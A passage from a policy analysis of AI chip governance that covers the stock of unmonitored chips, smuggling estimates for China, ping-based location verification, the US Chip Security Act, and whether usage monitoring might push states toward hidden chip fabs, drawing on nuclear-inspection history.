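Ansari also warns that a few governments can insist on monitoring features in advanced chips only while a few firms make nearly all of them. Ansari expects this period to end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. If research had begun when the taxonomy came out, the five-and-a-half-to-eight-year estimate would put widespread deployment between late 2031 and spring 2034. That is well before the optimistic date, but only the fastest programme would finish before the pessimistic one.

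These dates are scenarios rather than model results, and recent evidence on concentration is mixed. Chip design is spreading out somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of total AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. Shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A rule about chip features would have to apply to all of these designers.

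Manufacturing looks more firmly concentrated. CNAS (2026) reported in May that industry leaders consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on expansion, and quoted a Broadcom executive on the constraints at TSMC. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This comparison gives no sign that Chinese supply has caught up, though one site is a poor measure of a country's chip output.

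Two of the trends that Ansari says are closing the window, more efficient algorithms and distributed training, would weaken monitoring even if TSMC kept its position. Concentration among chipmakers is crucial if the United States and its allies want to impose mechanisms on unwilling buyers. It matters less under a treaty that includes China, which could require Chinese firms to put the same mechanisms in their own chips, although verifying that they had done so would be difficult.

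### The chips already in use

Even if new chips had perfect monitoring hardware, the old ones would keep running without it. The faster total computing power grows, the less those old chips would matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

**Illustration.** Assume that sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year, that they continue to do so, and that nobody ever retires a chip. If this year's sales come to 100 units of computing power, last year's were 40, the year before's 16, and so on. All the years together add up to about 167 units. This year's sales are therefore 60% of the total, and the latest two years' sales are 84%. More generally, if yearly sales grow by a factor of *g*:

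share of the total sold in the latest *n* years = 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ

total after *d* years ÷ total today = *g*ᵈ

Suppose monitoring features take three years to arrive and every chip sold from then on has them. The stock of unmonitored chips will by then be about 16 times (2.5³) today's total. It would be about 4 times today's total after a delay of 18 months, the low end of CNAS's range, and about 39 times after four years.

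The share of unmonitored chips would then fall quickly, to 40% after one year of monitored sales and 16% after two. This helps explain how Scher and Thiergart could fit the spread of new chips into a total of two to five years. After the four years Ansari allows, the unmonitored share would be only 3%, so the two estimates may partly reflect different ideas of how much coverage is enough.

Steady growth seems a reasonable assumption for the recent past. In this model the total grows as fast as sales, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. An overnight switch is less realistic. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 6,100 H100s in the first quarter they were on sale and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023, when it was still selling a few of the older A100s. Chips then take perhaps three to six months to go from sale to operation.

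Epoch AI previously estimated that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. If generations are two years apart, the last unmonitored generation would already be two years old when its monitored successor arrived, and would fall below half about two years later, compared with only nine months in the illustration.

A falling percentage can also mislead, because the old chips still exist. Sixteen times the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is more than 300 million. A cluster of 20,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months, would need fewer than one in 10,000 of them. The number of old chips is therefore the measure that matters for enforcing a fixed threshold, but the percentage is a better guide for overseeing only the most capable models, since the largest training runs keep needing more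 chips.

Slower growth has two opposite effects, as the table shows. Each row assumes that growth has always been at the rate given.

| Yearly growth in sales | Latest year's share | Latest two years' share | Unmonitored stock after a three-year delay | Time until unmonitored chips are a tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 16 times today's | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 8 times today's | 3.3 years |
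| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 3.4 times today's | 5.7 years |

If growth slows, a delay does less damage, but the old chips remain a large share of the total for longer. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold today, a three-year delay would leave about 5 times today's stock. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales appear in the data.

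Retiring old chips would make little difference at first. If every chip lasted exactly five years and sales grew 2.5-fold a year, only 1% of all chips ever sold would have been retired. At the switch to monitored chips, 60% of the unmonitored stock would be less than a year old, so most of it would still be running four years later. With 1.5-fold growth, retirement would remove about 13% of the computing power ever sold.

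Owners don't seem to be retiring chips quickly either. CNAS found in 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, because demand had exceeded supply. Long rental contracts also keep chips in use for several years, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes for OpenAI. And someone planning a secret training run might keep old chips long after a commercial operator would have replaced them with more energy-efficient ones.

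### Retrofitting and stopgaps

Firmware updates are the cheapest way to shrink the stock of unmonitored chips, because they could add monitoring to existing chips. CNAS's plan starts with an update that would give exported chips an early form of operating licence. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and later generations would be hard enough to tamper with that inspections would matter less. Each step would be useful before the next was ready.

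Scher and Thiergart think it very unlikely that firmware licences on current chips would withstand attacks by a state, though they think security cameras might partly make up for this. Baker and colleagues add that manufacturers cannot repair flaws in a chip's circuits after making it, and that some firmware is stored in memory that no update can change. If the flaws were serious enough, on-chip monitoring might require replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion by their calculation, and the stock at the end of 2025 was about five times as large.

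Adding hardware to existing chips might be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years. Inspectors could then fit it to existing chips, and suppliers could add it to new ones on their way to data centres. This would avoid waiting for a new generation of AI chips, but somebody would have to handle every machine.

Off-chip monitors, such as power meters and network taps, are the other stopgap. They can be simpler than a flexHEG, but Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could take one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Installing one per server rack would be far quicker but would leave a wider margin of error. The strongest network taps would be slow to deploy because they require changes to proprietary equipment next to the chip.

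Scher and Thiergart describe a version they think could be ready in under two years. Like Kimpson's detector, it would flag anything that differed from recordings of permitted work. Inspectors would need to see the owner's code while making the recordings, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until the secrets they had seen were out of date.

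Off-chip monitors will probably become less adequate over time. A meter that misses 5% of a site's computation misses a larger amount as the site grows, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed to train a dangerous model. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think off-chip monitoring best suits the early years of an agreement. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start even sooner.

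Every kind of retrofit depends on knowing where the old chips are. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking existing chips and their resales well before the monitoring hardware is ready.

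## Does monitoring encourage chip smuggling, or expose it?

Each year of delay adds to the stock of unmonitored chips, and a monitoring rule might make those chips more valuable. If two H100s differed only in that one reported on its use, most buyers would pay about the same for either, but a developer planning a forbidden training run would pay a good deal more for the unmonitored one. Dealers would then have a reason to collect unmonitored chips and sell them secretly to such developers.

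The reply to this argument is that the export restriction creates the motive to smuggle, not the monitor. A Chinese company pays a smuggler well over the normal price for an H100 because American law forbids the sale, and it would pay as much if no chips had monitors. Monitoring raises the smuggler's risk, since a chip that reports regularly is harder to divert unnoticed.

The only large body of evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling began and grew under those controls while the chips had no on-chip tracking, so monitoring cannot have caused the existing smuggling, though it might still add to it.

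A rough model shows where each argument applies. Smuggling a chip pays as long as

resale price − purchase price − cost of moving the chip > probability of detection × loss on detection

Suppose a chip costs $25,000, sells for $45,000 in China and takes $5,000 to move. The smuggler makes $15,000 if the chip isn't detected. If detection would cost $100,000 per chip in fines, seized goods and lost suppliers, smuggling is profitable on average when the probability of detection is below 15%. A stricter export ban encourages smuggling by raising the resale price, while tracking discourages it by raising the probability of detection. But if only some chips carry a tracker, smugglers will bid for the others and push up their price. How much tracking encourages smuggling therefore depends mostly on how many untracked chips remain for sale and how many people want them.

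### The scale of the trade

In October 2023, when there was little smuggling to measure, CNAS (2023) simulated how many chips a concerted effort might smuggle into China each year. The results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In the best case for smugglers, about 4% of all AI chips made in 2025 could end up in China.

The outcome seems to have been near the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

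Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. The first estimate starts from diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

In the larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that most of the servers did.

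The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Prosecutors had brought no public charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

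The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = amount alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total smuggled is then 600,000 if a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, 1.5 million if a tenth has, and about 190,000 if four-fifths has. Epoch AI uses roughly a quarter as its central value, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The analogy is reasonable, but this guess adds more uncertainty to the estimate of diverted chips than any other factor.

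The second estimate is based on sales by dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly enough for journalists to find them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The simulation seldom combines two low or two high extremes, but the result still varies a great deal. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

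The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. This agreement adds only a little confidence in the estimates, because their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Both methods also rely heavily on press reports, some of which probably describe the same chips.

Two earlier estimates are lower. In 2025, CNAS published an estimate for 2024 by its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to include 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

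| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in the kind of chip than in the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and it counts a B200 as roughly two and a half H100s. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's median of 466,000 when both are counted in chips rather than H100-equivalents. The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of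 the CNAS method for the resale side.

All three cover only chips that physically entered China. They leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI wrote, and chips sent to other destinations. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

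### What drives the smuggling

A 2025 rule change gives some evidence about why chips are smuggled. Nvidia had designed a less powerful chip, the H20, to comply with earlier export controls, and Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export it to China. Over the next three months, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China. The US lifted the restriction in July, and Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips then appeared to fall.

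Monitoring did not change in those months, so the episode supports the view that restrictions create the motive for smuggling. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the B200, the chip that smugglers' customers most wanted, was becoming available around the same time. China also restricted imports of the H20 soon after the US allowed them again, and it is unclear whether the black market then recovered.

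Most of the large cases are still allegations, but one smaller case has ended in a conviction. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. According to the Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips since October 2024, using false shipping papers. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China.

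Investigators built that case without help from the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker in a crate can expose one delivery, but only if officials already suspect it. Chips that could report their own location would let officials check every delivery, and keep checking after someone had unpacked the crate.

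### Finding a chip by signal delay

In a location check by signal delay, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet and times the signed reply. Since the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 kilometres through optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and within 400 if the signal went by fibre. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light, and about 20 through fibre. The 4-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland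 China.

A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip might be in China, the network might be busy, or the cable might take an indirect route. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so tampering with the timing can only make a chip look further away than it is. Because slow replies are ambiguous, the verifier also needs landmarks fairly close to wherever legitimate buyers keep their chips.

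The method can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre takes only about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 kilometres and back, so even small delays in network equipment matter. The method is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China but too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city, and it may leave doubt about a site near a border.

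A satellite receiver would be far more precise than signal delay, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that signal delay is harder to falsify and still precise enough to enforce export controls. IAPS also thought a software-only version was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

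As Scher and Thiergart warned, the weak point is the chip's private key, because another machine in an approved country could answer with a stolen copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, so it is too early to say whether it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips from the same production line.

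Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software now uses server readings and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the world's stock, but use on this scale is much stronger evidence of feasibility than a laboratory prototype. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to use the software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

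### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough published assessment of whether location checks would help. It compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inferring location from the networks a chip connects to, and the signal-delay check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

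CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, calculating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, Feldgoise told Tavenner. This is probably because another ping costs almost nothing once the system exists, while another inspection requires somebody to travel to a data centre.

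Besides their cost, physical inspections depend on the host country's permission, as Nvidia discovered when it began checking on chips after delivery in 2025. Its general counsel told two House committees in December 2026 that the Malaysian government had blocked access to one site, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). He responded by stopping sales to Megaspeed. A single visit may also achieve little. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes an order of 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

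CSET expects pings to help mainly by generating leads, and it would still keep inspections to follow them up. This matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small budget.

Suppose an agency is responsible for 100,000 exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 3,000. If it inspects chips at random, 3% of its inspections find a diverted one. Suppose also that 80% of the diverted chips fail a location check, along with 2% of the others because of faults and network trouble. The check then flags 2,400 diverted chips and 1,940 others, so if the agency inspects only flagged chips, 55% of its inspections find a diverted one. If the smugglers learned to defeat the check for nine-tenths of their chips, it would flag only 300 of them, and the success rate would fall to 13%. That is still four times better than random inspection, but most of the smuggled chips would pass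 the check, which could mislead an agency that trusted the results.

CSET concludes that location verification would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount, help enforcement and make smuggling more expensive, but that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. His simulations compare two ways of finding diverted chips, so they cannot be used to estimate how many fewer chips smugglers would divert.

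An AI chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and a location check is useless without a record of where the chip is supposed to be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location through every change of hands, and that a certified third party run the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. Its members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions and compares them with the original. The amended bill has three deadlines:

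- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has diverted them. The original bill allowed 180 days.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule on reporting to BIS. The duty to report applies whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in legal hands, and when there is evidence of tampering.
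- Within two years, up from one, it must finish an assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them, where the original said that it "shall".

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and any enhanced ones perhaps not until December 2030. The bill addresses usage monitoring through the assessment, which includes workload verification, or ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing. The bill requires only a study of workload verification and does not make it a condition of export.

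The reporting rule may matter more than the choice of technology. It requires a report when a chip stops responding, so a smuggler could not avoid attention just by disconnecting it. Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as breaking or sitting in a warehouse, and the bill allows the owner reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

The word "mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department decides which will do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies, and pings. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be surprise visits, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. A more basic worry is that the department could satisfy the bill with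 something much weaker than the system CSET recommends, since only inspections and pings, of these options, passed CSET's tests.

The bill also leaves out the feature that would hurt smugglers most. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A diverted chip would therefore keep working at full speed, and its buyer in China would lose nothing if it were listed as missing. Only the middlemen, who have to keep buying from suppliers within reach of American law, would be deterred. An expiring licence, like the one in Petrie's offline design, would make the diverted chip itself less valuable, but it would also make older chips without this feature more valuable.

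### Industry objections and the bill's progress

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its engineers may have been more confident. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America.

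Foster's account alone is weak evidence, since he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later, which makes his account easy to believe. The association may still be right about its other members, who might have more work to do. "Untested" is also still a fair description of a system that has to withstand smugglers trying to defeat it.

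Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made two further objections when the bill was new. The first was that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque data centres. This looks weaker after the CSET study and Nvidia's announcement, neither of which depends on following every chip continuously. The second was that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be running services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and better signal timing would not show which.

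In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

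Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his approval was the last one the three bills needed to join the package. The text was due within days, and Congress had yet to vote on it. One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The package would therefore tighten a restriction and introduce tracking at roughly the same time, so if smuggling changed afterwards, it would be hard to tell which was responsible.

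Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would need no new technology. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in 2025. It would give people who report export-control violations a share of the resulting fines. A smuggler's colleague can report a diverted chip whether or not it has a tracker, so the rewards would raise the smuggler's risk without giving anyone a reason to prefer untracked chips.

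### From location to use

Export controls show that a restriction by itself can create a large black market. Epoch AI's median estimate implies enough smuggled chips to fill 33 clusters of 20,000 H100s, each large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips are probably scattered, since much of the reported trade consists of orders for tens or hundreds of chips, though some buyers ordered thousands. Still, if 3% of the world's computing power went untracked under a treaty, it would be enough for several forbidden training runs.

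Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued in April 2026 that the grey market was growing faster than the system meant to contain it, and that people will get around any single point of control. Enforcement has since had some successes, and Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips. Both views concern rules about who may own a chip, so they offer little evidence about the effects of monitoring how chips are used.

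Usage monitoring would affect a different group of people. A location check reveals very little about a law-abiding cloud company in Malaysia, so it gives that company almost no reason to look for untracked chips. A record of training runs is more sensitive, even for a developer who is entitled to its chips. The argument that monitoring creates its own black market is therefore stronger for usage monitoring than for location checks. The history of chip smuggling cannot settle that argument, because smugglers so far have mostly been trying to get around a ban on sales.

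How much monitoring encourages smuggling should depend on how much the monitor reveals. An honest developer has little reason to avoid a flexible guarantee that reports only "within the limit", but much more reason to avoid a system that needs a full training transcript, even if the check happens inside a trusted cluster. Owners who want to break the rule would pay extra for an unmonitored chip in either case.

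Usage monitoring could also reduce smuggling if governments offered it in place of a ban, much as Petrie suggested for firmware licences. In the earlier illustration, a customer whom the ban now excludes could buy a monitored chip for $25,000 instead of a smuggled one for $45,000. Only buyers who valued secrecy at more than $20,000 a chip would keep buying from smugglers. They might include the buyers a treaty most needs to catch, and Chinese buyers who distrust American chips might refuse the offer. But a smaller black market is easier to police, and investigators would have fewer ordinary companies to sort through.

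The Chip Security Act could provide the first direct evidence on whether tracking some chips makes untracked ones more valuable. As Rehman quotes it, its tracking requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so chips already in place would seem to be exempt until someone moves or sells them. If those older chips begin to sell on the black market for more than tracked chips of the same model, the price difference will measure how much buyers will pay to avoid a location check. It would also be a lower bound on what they would pay to avoid a usage monitor, provided they object to a record of their work at least as much as to a record of their chips' location.

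## Would monitoring push states to hide chip production?

Unlike smugglers, who can only move chips that others have made, a state can make its own chips without monitors in a secret factory. If monitoring made this attractive, inspectors could end up knowing less about the world's AI chips than before.

No state has yet had to respond to usage monitoring, so the evidence comes from export controls, nuclear inspections, and researchers' judgments about what a hidden fab would require.

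### The argument and its premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. A binding rule stops a state from doing something it wants to do, such as training a more capable model than the rule allows.
2. Monitoring closes off the cheap way to break the rule, which is to misuse chips the state has already declared.
3. The state can make AI chips that have no monitors.
4. It can make them without other states finding out.

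A government may want its own chip industry to create jobs, supply its armed forces or protect itself against an embargo, and it can pursue all these aims openly. It has a reason to hide a fab only if someone would otherwise stop it, punish it or insist on inspecting the fab. Whether a monitoring rule creates such a reason depends on what the rule covers.

| What the rule covers | Reason to make one's own chips | Reason to hide the fab |
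|---|---|---|
| Monitors on exported chips | Strong for buyers who distrust the monitors | Weak, since the rule doesn't apply to the buyer's own fabs |
| Use of declared chips, under a treaty | Strong if chips from new fabs escape the rule | Some, since a large undeclared supply would arouse suspicion |
| Chip use and chip production, under a treaty | Weaker if members can still buy or make monitored chips | Strong for a state that intends to cheat |

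*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, covers chip production as well as use. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and any fab where they could not do this would have to stop production. A fab without inspectors would break the treaty even if nobody used its chips. Without this rule, a member could openly make unlimited unmonitored chips, but the rule also gives a member that wants to cheat a reason to hide its fab.

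Barnett makes a similar argument about finished chips. He suggests that states expecting a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile computing power beforehand, so that they would still have unmonitored chips when the ban took effect. Scher also allows that some actors would try to continue prohibited development in secret under an agreement, and his catalogue of verification methods has a separate group for covert projects.

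Some rules would burden a state much more than others. A duty to report large training runs is a small burden, and hardly anyone would build a secret fab to avoid it. A ban on the most capable models could be a much larger one. Barnett expects strong incentives to build such models despite the risks, especially models that could automate AI research, because their danger may be less obvious. A government that thought it might lose control of a model would have less to gain from cheating. It is therefore plausible that monitoring under a strict treaty would push a state to hide chip production, at least if that state thinks the danger is exaggerated, but the case is weak for most of the rules now in law.

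### What happened when inspectors watched nuclear sites

Nuclear inspections offer the longest record of how states respond to monitoring of their declared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews that record.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits nearly all states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Under the agreements the IAEA began using in the early 1970s, these states declare their nuclear facilities and the material inside, and inspectors check the declarations. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while their agreements were in force, and the safeguards did not enable the IAEA to detect them.

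States that wanted to cheat left the inspected nuclear sites alone and worked elsewhere, as the argument about monitoring predicts. That pattern is much weaker evidence that inspections made any state want to cheat. Governments seek nuclear weapons for security and prestige, and a government that wanted them could have misused its declared facilities if nobody had been checking. Inspections probably had more effect on where states did the work than on whether they did it.

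The inspectors missed the secret sites partly because negotiators had not designed the system to find them. Baker collects four explanations from nuclear experts:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them.
- They thought that building a complete nuclear fuel cycle would be too difficult for most states.
- They considered it politically unacceptable to let inspectors look anywhere they liked.
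- They knew of no good methods by which the IAEA could find undeclared sites.

The weakness became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers through a new kind of agreement called an Additional Protocol. A state that accepts one must report more of its nuclear-related activities and, with some exceptions, let inspectors visit other locations at 24 hours' notice. But each state has to ratify its own protocol, and many have not.

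Baker found almost no known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons with an Additional Protocol in force. The exception is Iran, where inspectors discovered undeclared activities but could not establish the details. The protocol's wider inspection powers may have deterred secret programmes, or governments with something to hide may have avoided signing. The record since the late 1990s is too short to distinguish between these explanations. Some programmes may also remain undiscovered.

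For AI, this history suggests giving inspectors the right to look beyond declared data centres from the start. If a treaty covered only declared chips until a scandal forced negotiators to extend it, a cheating state might have years to build something elsewhere. Baker, however, recommends starting with an incomplete system whose powers governments can extend quickly, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The nuclear system was slow to improve largely because the extension needed so many separate ratifications.

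The nuclear comparison fails in several ways, some of which would make chip inspectors' work easier. A handful of firms control the main steps in making advanced chips, while suppliers of uranium and nuclear equipment are spread over many countries. A hidden fab would also have to keep making new and better chips, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a state can keep weapons material for decades.

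Other differences make the inspectors' work harder. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect some distance away, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Governments also negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do. In 2023, Baker judged that some of AI's dangers were more speculative than those of nuclear weapons and that states would probably tolerate less burden from inspections to prevent them, though he thought this could change.

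### Can a state make its own AI chips?

No country has the whole supply chain for leading-edge AI chips inside its borders. Even the United States depends on ASML and TSMC. A state that wanted to make unmonitored chips on its own would have to replace foreign suppliers it has always relied on, or accept worse chips. China has gone furthest in trying to replace its foreign suppliers.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had processed tens of thousands of silicon wafers for Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910B, by October 2024. They put China about five years behind in advanced processors. They also passed on rumours that a large share of the chips failed to meet specifications, and thought the fabs would lose money without government subsidies. A state that wanted chips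 for a forbidden project might accept those losses, since it would not need to sell the chips at a profit.

SMIC and other Chinese firms cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so they use an older generation and build up fine patterns in several passes. According to CNAS (2025), this makes production slower and more expensive and ruins more of the chips. The finished chips are still worse than the best foreign ones, but CNAS thinks China could make enough of them this way to speed up its AI progress. The premise does not require a state to match Nvidia, because a larger number of slower chips can do the same training, although they need more space and electricity.

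In June 2026, Huawei and its rival Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Their share is a poor guide to volume, because Nvidia was retreating from that market at the same time. Judging by prices, supply seems tight. Huawei had raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller rivals had made similar increases.

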